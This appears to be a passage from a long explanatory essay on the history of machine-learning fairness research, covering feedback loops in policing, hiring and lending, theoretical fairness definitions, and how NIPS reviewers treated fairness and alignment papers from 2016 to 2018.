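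Hashimoto and colleagues used these answers to simulate how the user base would change. For African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for the other dialect. This is encouraging evidence about how people react to the two kinds of program, but the researchers did not observe real users leaving or returning. They also assigned each worker a dialect to type, which may not have been the worker's own.

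### Police patrols

Software that decides where to send police can distort its own data in a similar way, because officers discover crime only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that contains red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines where the only officer goes, and the ball is put back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. The mix of colours represents the software's estimate of where crime happens.

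If the neighbourhoods have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. More days of patrols don't correct the estimate. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, the second neighbourhood should get about 52% of patrols, but in the long run it gets all of them.

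Counting crimes that residents report can reduce the problem, because these reports don't depend on where officers go. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight and both reflect the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the second neighbourhood about 54% of patrols, which is almost right. Real reports are less reliable, since people in some areas report crime more often than people in others.

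Ensign and colleagues proposed discarding some records of discovered crimes before they reach the software. If officers go to one neighbourhood 90% of the time and to another 10% of the time, the police should keep 10% of the crimes they discover in the first and 90% of those they discover in the second. Multiplying the share of visits by the share of records kept gives 9% for both neighbourhoods, so any remaining difference in the records reflects a difference in crime. The police can do this without changing the software or knowing how it works.

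Ensign and colleagues tested the idea by simulating patrols in Oakland, California, using crime records and estimates of drug use. One neighbourhood had 609 past incidents on record and another, chosen at random, had only 7. Their estimated drug crimes were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 a day, so the first should have received 61% of patrols. The urn model sent every patrol to the first neighbourhood until the correction was added, after which the share settled near 61%. The researchers also tried PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles police were using. Its patrol shares fluctuated wildly from one simulated year to another, even when it also had reported crimes to learn from. With the correction, they were still noisy but varied around the right figure.

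The correction removes bias caused by where officers go, but it can't remove bias in whom they stop or arrest there, because the model assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate.

### Hiring

Feedback can also strengthen the case for demographic parity. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) considers two groups of workers with the same range of ability but different reputations, where a group's reputation is the share of its members who do well at work. Training costs more for people in the group with the worse reputation, because they have fewer resources and opportunities. If employers apply one standard to everybody, they treat equally trained people equally, but fewer people in that group find training worthwhile, so its reputation stays low and the inequality continues.

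Hu and Chen's solution applies only to temporary jobs, which workers in the model need before they can get permanent ones. Employers must hire the same share of each group for temporary jobs, but can hire freely for permanent jobs based on past performance. More people from the disadvantaged group get temporary jobs, the group's reputation improves, and training becomes cheaper for the next generation. Hu and Chen proved that the two groups' reputations eventually become equal. The rule can then be dropped, because employers would hire equal shares without it.

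They also proved that if employers want more skilled workers than they can find, the rule eventually makes the disadvantaged group better off and nobody worse off. When demand for skilled workers is limited, having more of them can push down wages, so some people may end up worse off.

Liu and colleagues found that demographic parity can harm a group by selecting people who will probably fail. In Hu and Chen's model, demographic parity changes who is likely to succeed, because it gives people more reason to train and makes training cheaper. Both results can be right, since a first job may improve the prospects of a worker's whole group, while a loan that a borrower can't repay mainly damages their own. But Hu and Chen's result depends on linked assumptions about reputation and training, and a policy maker would need evidence that they hold in a particular industry.

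The policing paper appeared at FAT\* and the hiring paper at the Web Conference, not at NeurIPS or ICML.

### What changes over many rounds

Liu and colleagues limited their analysis to a single round, partly because they thought economic conditions might matter more than lending policy over longer periods. Some of their conclusions hold despite that limit. In their model, a lender that only wants profit doesn't lower a group's expected mean score in any round, so it can't lower it over many rounds either. A single-round example is also enough to show that a fairness rule can do immediate harm.

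Their comparisons between policies are less reliable. A policy with a smaller gain in the first round may do better later, because people who repay can qualify for more loans. The lending rate at the top of the outcome curve is the best for a single round, but another rate may do better over ten years. A one-round model also can't show whether a fall in scores is temporary or leads to more refusals and further decline.

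Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google extended the lending model to many rounds in 2020. They compared a lender that maximised profit with one that followed equality of opportunity (Srinivasan 2020, *ML-fairness-gym*). The second lender sometimes set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group, whose scores then fell further behind, but that group also received many more loans. Whether the rule helped the group depends on whether you judge welfare by credit scores or by access to credit. In Liu and colleagues' credit-score simulation, the same rule had hardly any effect on scores compared with profit maximisation, so its effects also depend on the details of the model.

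D'Amour and colleagues also found that a lender can satisfy equality of opportunity every year and still violate it overall. Suppose it approves 50% of reliable applicants in each group in the first year and 80% in the second. Group A has 100 reliable applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, while group B has 300 and then 100. Over the two years, the lender approves 72.5% of reliable applicants in group A but 57.5% in group B.

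VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* describes a NeurIPS 2020 paper that identified two competing effects of selecting more people from a disadvantaged group. It can help them get ahead, but it can also reduce their motivation to improve. Fairness rules helped only when the first effect was stronger. If the groups were already equal, which the researchers thought was rare, a rule could make them unequal.

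### Performative prediction

In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Moritz Hardt and two colleagues proposed performative prediction, a general framework for such problems. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it was meant to predict. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) gives the example of a judge who detains a defendant to prevent a new crime. If the judge succeeds, the records will not show whether the prediction was right.

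Organisations often respond to such changes by retraining their programs on new data. Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which repeated retraining reaches an equilibrium, where the program fits the population that its own predictions have produced. This helps keep predictions accurate, but an equilibrium isn't necessarily fair. In Hashimoto and colleagues' example, where some users want −1 and others want 1, a program that serves only one side can be stable.

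Long-run fairness has since become its own research area. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) surveyed it in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, starting their literature search with a few well-known papers, including those by Liu, by Hu and Chen, and by D'Amour. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) sorts feedback loops into five types. One is the sampling loop, in which decisions affect who appears in the data, as when dissatisfied users leave.

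*FairSense* (2025) simulates lending, policing and a program that scores patients' risk from opioids to find which features of a system matter most for long-term fairness. In the policing simulation, getting better at discovering crime outside the supposed hot spots was important, which fits Ensign and colleagues' diagnosis. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates lending in which applicants can leave a bank that seems unfair to them. A causal definition of fairness kept similar shares of each group while reducing long-term unfairness.

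*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) reports that one short-term fairness goal, based on how much people benefit from decisions, may be compatible with long-term equality. But it also discusses earlier research in which barring a program from directly using the protected attribute made long-term equality harder to achieve.

### Can a fairer policy also help the lender?

Liu and colleagues treated fairness as a cost to the lender. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, used a version of the same lending model to ask whether that cost can disappear once loans have changed the borrowers. The lender expects to lose very little by approving an applicant just below its break-even point, and if the applicant repays, they come back as a better customer.

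Valdrighi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, if a lender gives fairness little or no weight, some fairer policy is at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group in the next round, and strictly better for one of them. The main condition is that a borderline applicant from the disadvantaged group will, on average, cost the lender less afterwards if approved than if refused. For a lender that counts only profits and losses on actual loans, this condition holds whenever repayment raises scores.

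The result applies most directly to a lender that tries to help the worse-off group, because such a lender never reduces anyone's approval rate. A lender that only wants to close the gap can do so partly by refusing more people in the better-off group. In a simulation using credit scores from the same source, this raised the score white applicants needed from about 600 to 700, and the lender lost more from those refusals than it gained from lending to more black applicants.

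In simulations of the first approach, Valdrighi and colleagues varied how much repayment raised scores. They found that the lender should lower the score it required from black applicants from about 655 to no more than 620 when repayment added 37.5 points, 580 when it added 75, and 550 when it added 150. Any smaller reduction left room for an improvement that would have made neither side worse off in the next round. The threshold for white applicants stayed the same.

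These figures leave out the lender's losses on the extra loans in the first round. Those losses are tiny for applicants just below the break-even point, but they grow as the threshold falls. The simulations also measure the group's welfare by how many people the lender refuses, whereas Liu and colleagues measured it by credit scores. A lower threshold can reduce refusals and still lower the group's credit scores.

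One of Valdrighi and colleagues' tests shows that the lender's own measure of success can be misleading. They assumed that repayment never raises scores and that every default lowers them by 150 points. As the lender approved more black applicants, their average chance of repaying fell. But the lender's decisions in the next round became more accurate, because many of the new borrowers had defaulted and the lender could now correctly refuse them.

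## What did theoretical computer scientists bring to fairness research?

Theoretical computer scientists use proofs to study what computers can and can't do. They brought to fairness research a method that had already succeeded in cryptography and privacy: define the goal exactly, prove how far a program can achieve it, and calculate what must be given up to achieve it. They also helped write four of the five fairness papers counted at NIPS 2016 and ICML 2017. Their reputations may have made the subject more respectable, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

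### Treating similar people similarly

Cynthia Dwork was famous for her research on privacy when she turned to fairness in 2011. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), she explained that she wanted a new problem with some social purpose and expected algorithms to influence which loans and college places people could get.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which appeared at a theory conference in 2012, proposed a definition now known as individual fairness. It requires a measure d(x, y) of how different two people are for the purpose of a particular decision. The decision rule M gives each person a probability of each possible outcome. The rule is fair if, for every pair of people,

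D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures the difference between their probabilities. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. For yes-or-no decisions, the simplest version says that two people's chances of approval can differ by no more than the distance between them.

Suppose a lender has three applicants. The distance is 0.1 between Ana and Ben, 0.3 between Ben and Cal, and 0.4 between Ana and Cal.

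| Applicant | Lender's expected gain from approval | Chance of approval, no fairness rule | Chance of approval, individual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +3 | 100% | 100% |
| Ben | +1 | 100% | 90% |
| Cal | −2 | 0% | 60% |

Without the rule, Ben and Cal get opposite decisions although they are fairly similar. The last column shows the most profitable fair policy, which reduces the lender's expected profit from 4 to 2.7. If approving Cal cost 5 instead of 2, the lender would do best by approving Ana 40% of the time, Ben 30% and Cal never. The distances therefore limit which policies the lender can choose, but the best of those also depends on the lender's gains and losses. A computer can find it efficiently because the problem is a linear programme.

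The "awareness" in the title means awareness of differences between groups. Suppose schools steer the strongest minority students towards science and the strongest majority students towards finance. A program that selects finance students without considering group membership will be fairly accurate overall, but it will choose the wrong minority students. A good measure of similarity would place minority science students close to majority finance students.

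Dwork and colleagues also showed when individual fairness guarantees demographic parity. They paired each member of one group with a member of the other so that the average distance within pairs was as small as possible. This average is the largest possible difference between the groups' approval rates under an individually fair rule. If it is 0.05, the rates can differ by at most five percentage points. If it is large, an individually fair rule could still refuse almost everyone in one group. For such cases, Dwork and colleagues suggested requiring demographic parity and relaxing the similarity condition between groups while keeping it within each group. Dwork compared this to Texas's policy of guaranteeing places at state universities to the top students from every high school.

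### The link with privacy

The definition grew out of differential privacy, which Dwork had helped invent. In *The Ethical Algorithm*, a talk about his book with Aaron Roth, Kearns (2019) explained why privacy needed a careful definition. A promise that no harm will ever come to people from a study that uses their data would be too strict. For example, a smoker who joined a medical study in 1950 might have faced a higher insurance premium if the study showed that smoking causes cancer. The promise would have ruled out the study, even though researchers would have reached the same conclusion without that person's records.

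Differential privacy limits how much including any one person's data can affect the answers from a database. If two databases differ by one record, the probability of any particular answer can differ by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.105 when ε = 0.1.

One version of individual fairness also limits the ratio between two people's probabilities of the same outcome to e^d(x, y). If you replace the people with databases and define the distance between them as ε times the number of records that differ, you get exactly differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues could therefore reuse a technique from privacy research to build fair rules more quickly. They proved that the technique's loss is limited when the distances have a simple enough structure, and that the loss of any fair rule can grow as the structure becomes more complex.

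The analogy is weakest in how distance is measured. Anyone can count the records that differ between two databases, but there is no comparable way to decide how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that justifying the measure was one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision.

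They pointed out that lenders who rely on credit scores already use such a measure. But if the scores understate one group's reliability, a rule based on them can satisfy the definition and still treat that group badly. By 2016, Dwork considered fairness "a much harder problem" than privacy and doubted that people could agree on who should count as similar. The right measure also depends on the decision. A difference in hair might justify showing two people different shampoo advertisements, but not different loans.

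This is a serious practical weakness, and it helps explain why most of the main-track papers used group definitions instead. But Dwork and colleagues had already noticed that an advertiser could satisfy demographic parity, a group definition, while targeting only part of a group. Kearns and colleagues later called a similar problem fairness gerrymandering.

### Learning whom to choose

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, NIPS 2016) compares people by their expected reward to the decision maker, so it needs no outside measure of similarity. The paper is a good example of how theorists work because it contains a definition, an algorithm with a guarantee and a proof that no algorithm can do much better.

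In the simplest version, a lender repeatedly chooses one of k groups to lend to. Each group has a fixed average reward, which the lender doesn't know, and each loan provides information only about the group that received it. The lending program is fair if, with high probability, it never favours a worse group over a better one:

P(choose group i) > P(choose group j) only if average reward of i > average reward of j.

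A lender that knew the averages could satisfy this without giving anything up, by always choosing the best group. But the lender has to learn the averages first. During learning, standard programs often choose an option because they have little data about it and it might turn out to be good, so they can favour a worse group.

The fair algorithm keeps a range of plausible averages for each group. Suppose the ranges are:

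- Group A: 0.70 to 0.80
- Group B: 0.62 to 0.72
- Group C: 0.55 to 0.65

The data already show that A is better than C. But A and B might be equal, so they must have the same chance of being chosen, and so must B and C. Each group therefore has a one-in-three chance. When more data separate C's range from B's, the program permanently stops choosing C.

Researchers measure the cost of learning as regret, which is the reward from always choosing the best option minus the reward the program actually expects to collect. Over T rounds, with a probability of at most δ that the program is ever unfair, the fair algorithm's regret is at most proportional to

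√(k³ × T × ln(Tk/δ)).

The average regret per round takes roughly k³ rounds to become small, compared with roughly k for a standard program. With ten groups, that is 1,000 rounds instead of 10, ignoring constant factors.

Joseph and colleagues then proved that every fair algorithm has this problem in some cases. They considered k groups in which neighbouring averages might be equal or might differ by an amount proportional to 1/k. Detecting that difference takes about k² loans to each group. Until then, a fair algorithm has to choose all k groups equally often, so it needs about k × k² = k³ rounds.

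Theoretical computer scientists also studied loan applicants with individual features. They showed that fair learning is closely tied to an older problem, in which a program must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know", and so they could reuse known results. If repayment depends on a weighted sum of the features, the number of rounds needed to learn fairly grows at a manageable rate as features are added. If repayment requires an unknown combination of conditions, such as a college degree and a clean driving record, the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

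The paper shows that fairness can reduce the decision maker's reward even when its requirements match the decision maker's goal. That would have been hard to discover without a precise definition. But the definition equates merit with the lender's expected reward. If discrimination has made someone less likely to repay, a program can favour other applicants and still count as fair. The definition also allows long periods in which good and bad applicants have the same chance of a loan, which the good applicants might consider unfair.

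### Did famous theorists make fairness respectable?

Six theorists appear repeatedly in the field's early history: Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Michael Kearns, Jon Kleinberg, Omer Reingold and Roth. Five of them co-wrote at least ten of the main-track fairness papers counted earlier.

| Conference | Fairness papers | Papers by these theorists | Theorists involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2016 | 3 | 2 | Hardt; Kearns and Roth |
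| ICML 2017 | at least 2 | 2 | Kearns and Roth (both papers) |
| NIPS 2017 | 9 | 2 | Hardt; Kleinberg |
| ICML 2018 | 12 | 3 | Hardt; Kearns and Roth; Reingold |
| NeurIPS 2018 | 12 | 1 | Reingold |
| Total | at least 38 | at least 10 | |

None of the ten papers is by Dwork, although she had co-written the 2013 ICML paper on fair representations. Kleinberg's best-known fairness result, the impossibility theorem, appeared at a theory conference.

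The theorists' share fell from four of the first five papers to six of the next 33. It could have fallen because these respected researchers made the subject safe for others to work on, because they noticed a good problem early, or because ProPublica's article drew everyone else in. The choice of names also exaggerates the pattern, because these six theorists are well known in fairness partly for their early papers.

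The acceptances also don't show that reviewers favoured famous authors. NIPS hid authors' names from reviewers in 2016. Joseph and colleagues had posted their paper online that May, so a reviewer could have known who wrote it, but there is no evidence that this affected the decision. Able researchers also tend to write better papers. To separate the effects of reputation and quality, you would need to compare acceptance rates for equally good papers by famous and unknown authors, but the conferences did not publish the papers they rejected. Alignment papers had prominent authors too, including Stuart Russell and Pieter Abbeel, so famous names alone probably don't explain why there were more papers on fairness.

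Theorists themselves gave other reasons for the field's growth. In the Simons Foundation's *New Simons Collaboration Aims to Provide a Mathematical Language for Fairness* (2021), Reingold credited foundational papers, including the 2012 definition and Kleinberg's theorem, and growing evidence of discrimination by machine learning systems. "Theoreticians really love impossibilities," he said, because they push people to be more creative. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Michael Kearns*, Kearns said that he and Roth had approached fairness "first and foremost from a technical angle" and had seen an opportunity to do something about harmful algorithms. Kearns also considered himself primarily a machine learning researcher, so he was not an outsider lending prestige to the field.

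People rarely say that their reputation helped them, so these accounts don't rule out that it did. Reputation could also have mattered before any paper reached a reviewer, by persuading students and colleagues that fairness was worth their time. Kun (2015) suggested something similar in *What Does It Mean for an Algorithm to Be Fair*, writing that theory's recent successes with security, trust and privacy had encouraged computer scientists to try to define fairness. Theorists could plausibly have raised the field's standing this way, but nobody has measured the effect.

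### A conference and a research programme

Theorists later founded their own conference, the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, or *FORC* (2019). The call for papers appeared on Roth's blog in October 2019. The organisers wanted mathematical research on computing and society, including "definitions, algorithms and lower bounds", and required proofs of all central claims. Of the six theorists, Dwork, Kleinberg and Reingold served on the steering committee, while Roth chaired a programme committee that included Hardt and Kearns. The first conference took place online in June 2020.

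That same month, the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science and mathematics, announced a research programme directed by Reingold. *Foundation Announces Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) lists cryptography and privacy among the fields that theory had already transformed. From January 2021, the foundation gave 13 researchers a total of $2 million a year for four years, with a possible extension to seven. The programme is still active, and the Simons Foundation's page *The Theory of Algorithmic Fairness* lists its next annual meeting for February 2027.

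Reingold compared the state of fairness research to cryptography in the 1980s, when many basic definitions were still missing. He expected fairness to need many definitions, as cryptography does, but hoped to organise them into families so that results about one could help with others. Guy Rothblum and colleagues used an algorithm from fairness theory to predict the risk of dying from COVID-19 in Israel, adjusting the predictions for groups with little data. Katrina Ligett showed that a bank might benefit from making some apparently risky loans to learn whether they really are risky.

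FORC and the Simons programme came too late to have caused the acceptances of 2016 to 2018, but they show that theorists remained interested and that a major funder considered fairness a serious mathematical subject.

### "Looking where the light is"

Critics often complain that theorists drew attention to the parts of fairness they could prove things about. Kearns partly agreed, saying on the podcast that researchers were "looking where the light is" and that no clever algorithm could undo the effects of racist policing once they were in the data. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, argued that researchers state the mathematical assumptions behind their proofs but pay much less attention to the moral ones. *Fairness in Learning*, for example, states the conditions of each theorem explicitly but spends much less space defending the idea that a person's merit equals their expected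 reward.

In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) surveyed people connected with FAccT (formerly FAT\*), the main fairness conference. Respondents rated research on algorithms fairly highly for intellectual merit, but noticeably lower for its impact on society and its priority for the future. Some complained of too much focus on technical results, and others that people at the conference spoke about engineers with disdain. Only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, so the survey is better evidence that these disagreements existed than of how common each view was.

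Theorists themselves have recognised the danger. In the plan for its 2022 annual meeting, the Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness warned that partial models and solutions "carry the risk of legitimizing discrimination". Kearns was also uneasy that scholars were inventing definitions without asking other people what they considered fair. His group had begun showing volunteers pairs of people from a criminal justice setting and asking whether fairness required treating them the same. Their answers could help supply the measure of similarity that the 2012 definition needs, but only if people agree more than Dwork expected.

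## What did NIPS reviewers write about fairness and alignment papers?

NIPS published the reviews of the papers it accepted, without the reviewers' names or scores. Reviewers called the problem important more often for fairness papers than for alignment papers. They nearly always discussed fairness itself, but often treated alignment papers as ordinary reinforcement learning research. In both fields, they wanted more evidence and complained about small technical contributions.

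The comparison uses 45 reviews, 26 of seven fairness papers and 19 of six alignment papers. The conference accepted 24 fairness papers and seven alignment papers from 2016 to 2018, so the fairness sample is less complete. The seven fairness papers sampled all date from 2016 or 2017.

### Six reviews of the equality-of-opportunity paper

In 2016, two of the six reviewers of the paper by Hardt and colleagues rated their own confidence as "expert", the highest of three levels. One of them called the paper "excellent" and fairness an "incredibly important and foundational problem". This reviewer particularly liked that the paper's approach gives decision makers an incentive to learn more about protected groups. Another reviewer recommended a full talk, which about 2% of submissions received that year, and expected people to study the paper in depth.

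The least confident reviewer wrote that fairness in learning was "not known to the typical NIPS reader" and wanted the abstract to explain it. This reviewer considered the method's assumption that recorded outcomes are unbiased a major flaw, even after reading the authors' reply, but expected the paper to inspire discussion and judged it a good contribution. A second reviewer also objected to that assumption.

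The other expert was "a little torn". This reviewer pointed out that ProPublica's article on COMPAS had already implied comparing errors between groups, and wanted Hardt and colleagues to cite it. The reviewer also worried that the paper did not compare its method with the many earlier ways of building fair classifiers. The remaining reviewer praised the paper but doubted whether it was fair to limit everyone to the accuracy possible for the group that is hardest to predict.

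These reviewers therefore noticed several of the paper's main weaknesses before publication. Even the critical ones accepted that fairness was a suitable subject for the conference.

### Four reviews of the paper on human–robot cooperation

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has four public reviews, fewer than the usual six. According to the University of Tübingen's *The review process for NIPS 2016* (2016), the conference asked area chairs to ensure each paper had at least three really competent reviewers. All four reviewers called themselves confident, but none claimed to be an expert.

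Krakovna's conference report for the Future of Life Institute described the paper as addressing the value alignment problem. None of the four reviewers used that term or mentioned safety. One summarised the paper as a model for "learning from demonstration problems", and the others described it as a framework or game for cooperation between a human and a robot. One reviewer asked for more explanation of an analogy with King Midas, whose food turned to gold because he had wished for everything he touched to do so. The story is a standard illustration of a badly chosen goal, but the reviewer was concerned only that some readers might not know it.

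The reviewers liked the general framework and the insight that a person teaching a robot may do better by not acting optimally. But one wanted an experiment with real data, and another complained that the first example came on page six and wanted to see important real-world situations that the model represents. Two found the theory straightforward or not particularly deep, and a third thought one proof was "either wrong or not clear enough".

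Some of these complaints were about the writing, not the subject. One reviewer found that the main text and the supplement defined the same planning problem differently. Reviewers of the equality-of-opportunity paper had trouble following its proofs and figures, but the one who complained most about the proofs added that they weren't wrong.

### How often reviewers called the problem important

Every fairness paper in the sample had at least one reviewer who described its problem as important or urgent. An expert reviewer of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), the paper on stereotypes in word embeddings, called the issue "timely and important". Two of the three reviewers of the paper by Pleiss and colleagues made similar comments about fairness in prediction. A reviewer of *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) thought the question was becoming more important as machine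 learning played a larger part in decisions about people.

Reviewers made similar comments about the other two causal papers. One wrote that the subject of *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) "clearly needs to be studied", and another wrote that *When Worlds Collide* (2017) addressed an important problem. The seventh paper, *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017), defines a program as fair if no group would prefer to be treated the way another group is. One of its reviewers considered it "paramount" that programs used for loans and medical treatment be fair.

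Only two alignment papers, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) and *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), had a reviewer who gave the importance of the problem as a reason to accept the paper. No reviewer did so for *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) or *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018).

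| Paper | Reviewers who called the problem important | What reviewers praised | What they wanted or doubted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fairness** | | | |
| Hardt and colleagues | 4 of 6 | Simple definition, likely influence | Assumption of unbiased outcomes, comparison with earlier methods |
| *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* | 1 of 5 | New problem, effective correction | Tests on ordinary language tasks, technical depth |
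| *Counterfactual Fairness* | 1 of 3 | Intuitive definition, good examples | Tests in which the causal assumptions fail |
| Pleiss and colleagues | 2 of 3 | Clear writing, thoroughness | Missing comparisons, unsurprising results |
| *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* | 1 of 3 | Causal account of discrimination | Experiments, clearer concepts |
| *When Worlds Collide* | 1 of 3 | Use of several causal models at once | More models, a rival method, feasibility |
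| *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* | 1 of 3 | Ideas borrowed from economics | Technical depth, more modest claims |
| **Alignment** | | | |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | 0 of 4 | General framework, insight about teaching | Real data, realistic examples, sounder proofs |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | 1 of 3 | Good results with little human effort | Novelty, explanation of odd results |
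| *Inverse Reward Design* | 1 of 3 | Elegant new problem | Realistic tests, clearer notation |
| *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | 0 of 3 | New problem, thorough theory | A concrete example, experiments |
| *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* | 0 of 3 | General result, new insight | Evidence from people, better-supported assumptions |
| *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* | 0 of 3 | Clear writing, strong results | Reliance on simulated people |

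Reviewers called the problem important in 11 of the 26 fairness reviews (42%) and 2 of the 19 alignment reviews (11%). Excluding the equality-of-opportunity paper lowers the fairness figure to 7 of 20 (35%), which narrows the gap by only about a quarter.

The count also depends on how strictly you read the reviews. It excludes reviewers who called a paper's result important without calling its problem important. It also excludes two reviewers of *Inverse Reward Design*: one called the topic "highly relevant" to the NIPS audience, and the other saw real-world relevance. If you include everyone who called the topic relevant or the contribution important or significant, the totals rise to 16 of 26 for fairness and 6 of 19 for alignment. Alignment reviewers no longer look indifferent on this broader count, though fairness reviewers still made such comments more often.

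### Whether reviewers discussed the motivation

Fairness papers usually state their motivation in the title, so reviewers could hardly avoid discussing it, and some went well beyond the paper. A reviewer of *Counterfactual Fairness* described a lender that treats women fairly when they apply for business loans. If customers then avoid businesses owned by women, those businesses will default more often. The reviewer asked whether a causal definition could account for this continuing discrimination.

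Reviewers often assessed alignment papers as technical work without discussing what might go wrong if an AI system pursued the wrong goal. About eight of the 19 reviews mention that concern at least in passing, and three of those are of *Inverse Reward Design*. Only two reviews use the phrase "value alignment".

Reviewers disagreed about the importance of *Occam's razor*. One called it a "novel and important insight in value alignment". Another doubted that it would have much impact, pointing out that researchers usually infer rewards to make a program imitate someone who performs a task well, and that existing methods perform well enough even when they don't recover the true reward. That view is reasonable if the goal is performance, but the paper was about learning what people want, and a program can imitate someone successfully without learning that.

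*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* received the most direct comment on its motivation. One reviewer thought the introduction's examples were good motivation but too broad to explain how the algorithms would work, and "a little too 'strong AI' to be helpful". Strong AI here means AI with something like general human intelligence. Another reviewer mentioned safety as one thing the hidden human preferences might represent.

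*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) originally had "for AI Safety" in its title and an abstract that began with safety. The final title omits those words, and the final abstract describes an agent that tries not to surprise a human by acting suboptimally. Reviewers may not have prompted the change, but it made the paper look more like standard reinforcement learning.

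The conference's subject headings fit this pattern. Fairness had become a recognised subject since 2016, and the listings for *Counterfactual Fairness* by Kusner, Loftus and colleagues and *Predict Responsibly* by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) both include the heading "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency". The *Occam's razor* paper by Armstrong and Mindermann, which is about alignment, is listed under its methods, reinforcement learning and Markov decision processes (a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions).

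### What evidence reviewers asked for

Reviewers wanted experiments in both fairness and alignment papers. One complained that *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* had none, "not even synthetic". *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had none either, and one of its reviewers thought some would have improved it. NIPS accepted both papers, so a theoretical paper in either field could be accepted without experiments.

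Reviewers of fairness papers often asked for a specific test on existing data. Two reviewers of the word-embedding paper asked whether the corrected embeddings still worked in ordinary language software, for example in recognising names. One of them also noted that everyone who had judged the stereotypes lived in the United States, although stereotypes differ between cultures. A reviewer of *Counterfactual Fairness* wanted experiments with measurement errors and mistaken causal assumptions, because both are likely in data on crime, housing and loans. A reviewer of the paper by Pleiss and colleagues asked why two of its three experiments omitted one competing method.

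Reviewers of alignment papers more often asked for tests with real people or in realistic situations. One thought the simple simulated worlds in *Inverse Reward Design* were suitable as illustrations, but wanted to see the method used on a real task with a human-supplied reward. Another criticised *Occam's razor* for making strong claims about human irrationality without an experiment with humans.

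Reviewers raised such questions even about the two papers that did use people. Both papers also ran experiments with a synthetic oracle, a program that compares clips by looking up the game's true score. In the 2017 paper, agents trained on these comparisons sometimes did better than agents trained on the true score. One reviewer found this "highly unexpected", since the comparisons contain less information, and was not satisfied with the explanation that the learned reward was smoother. Another suggested that people might judge how promising a situation looks as well as the reward collected so far, which could make their comparisons especially helpful for learning.

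Two reviewers of the 2018 Atari paper questioned whether the oracle was a good substitute for a person. One noted that comparisons by people nearly always led to worse results, and worried that people might be bad at making them. This reviewer suggested having people spend the same time on extra demonstrations instead, to test whether that produced a better agent.

### Complaints about technical depth

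Five of the 26 fairness reviews and about six of the 19 alignment reviews described at least part of the contribution as small, simple or unsurprising. In the harshest comments, one reviewer thought the word-embedding paper's mathematics was too simple for NIPS, while a reviewer of the 2017 paper on human preferences called its method a trivial extension of earlier ones and another found it "rather incremental". Both papers became very influential, so reviewers in either field could badly misjudge a paper's value by focusing on mathematical novelty.

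Some reviewers accepted a modest technical contribution because they thought the subject mattered. One wrote that the preference-based fairness paper did not add a huge amount to core computer science, but "I absolutely don't see this as a problem", partly because the paper was well motivated and fairness in machine learning was still poorly understood. A reviewer of *Counterfactual Fairness* gave it a weak accept as an important "concept" paper that needed clearer writing.

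Alignment papers could benefit in the same way. The most positive reviewer of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* noted that it had little theory and no guarantees, but recommended acceptance because the problem was important, the approach interesting and the experiments promising. The reviewer also predicted that the paper would get a lot of attention.

Some reviewers in both fields changed their minds after authors replied. A reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* could not assess its central formula because the notation was confusing, but raised the paper's score after the authors explained it. A reviewer of *Occam's razor* also raised its score after the authors defended a key assumption, but still thought another researcher had already proved one of the main theorems in a slightly different setting. A reviewer of *When Worlds Collide* was not persuaded by the reply and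 still found the paper's approach infeasible, because it requires fully specifying every candidate causal model.

### Reviews of rejected papers

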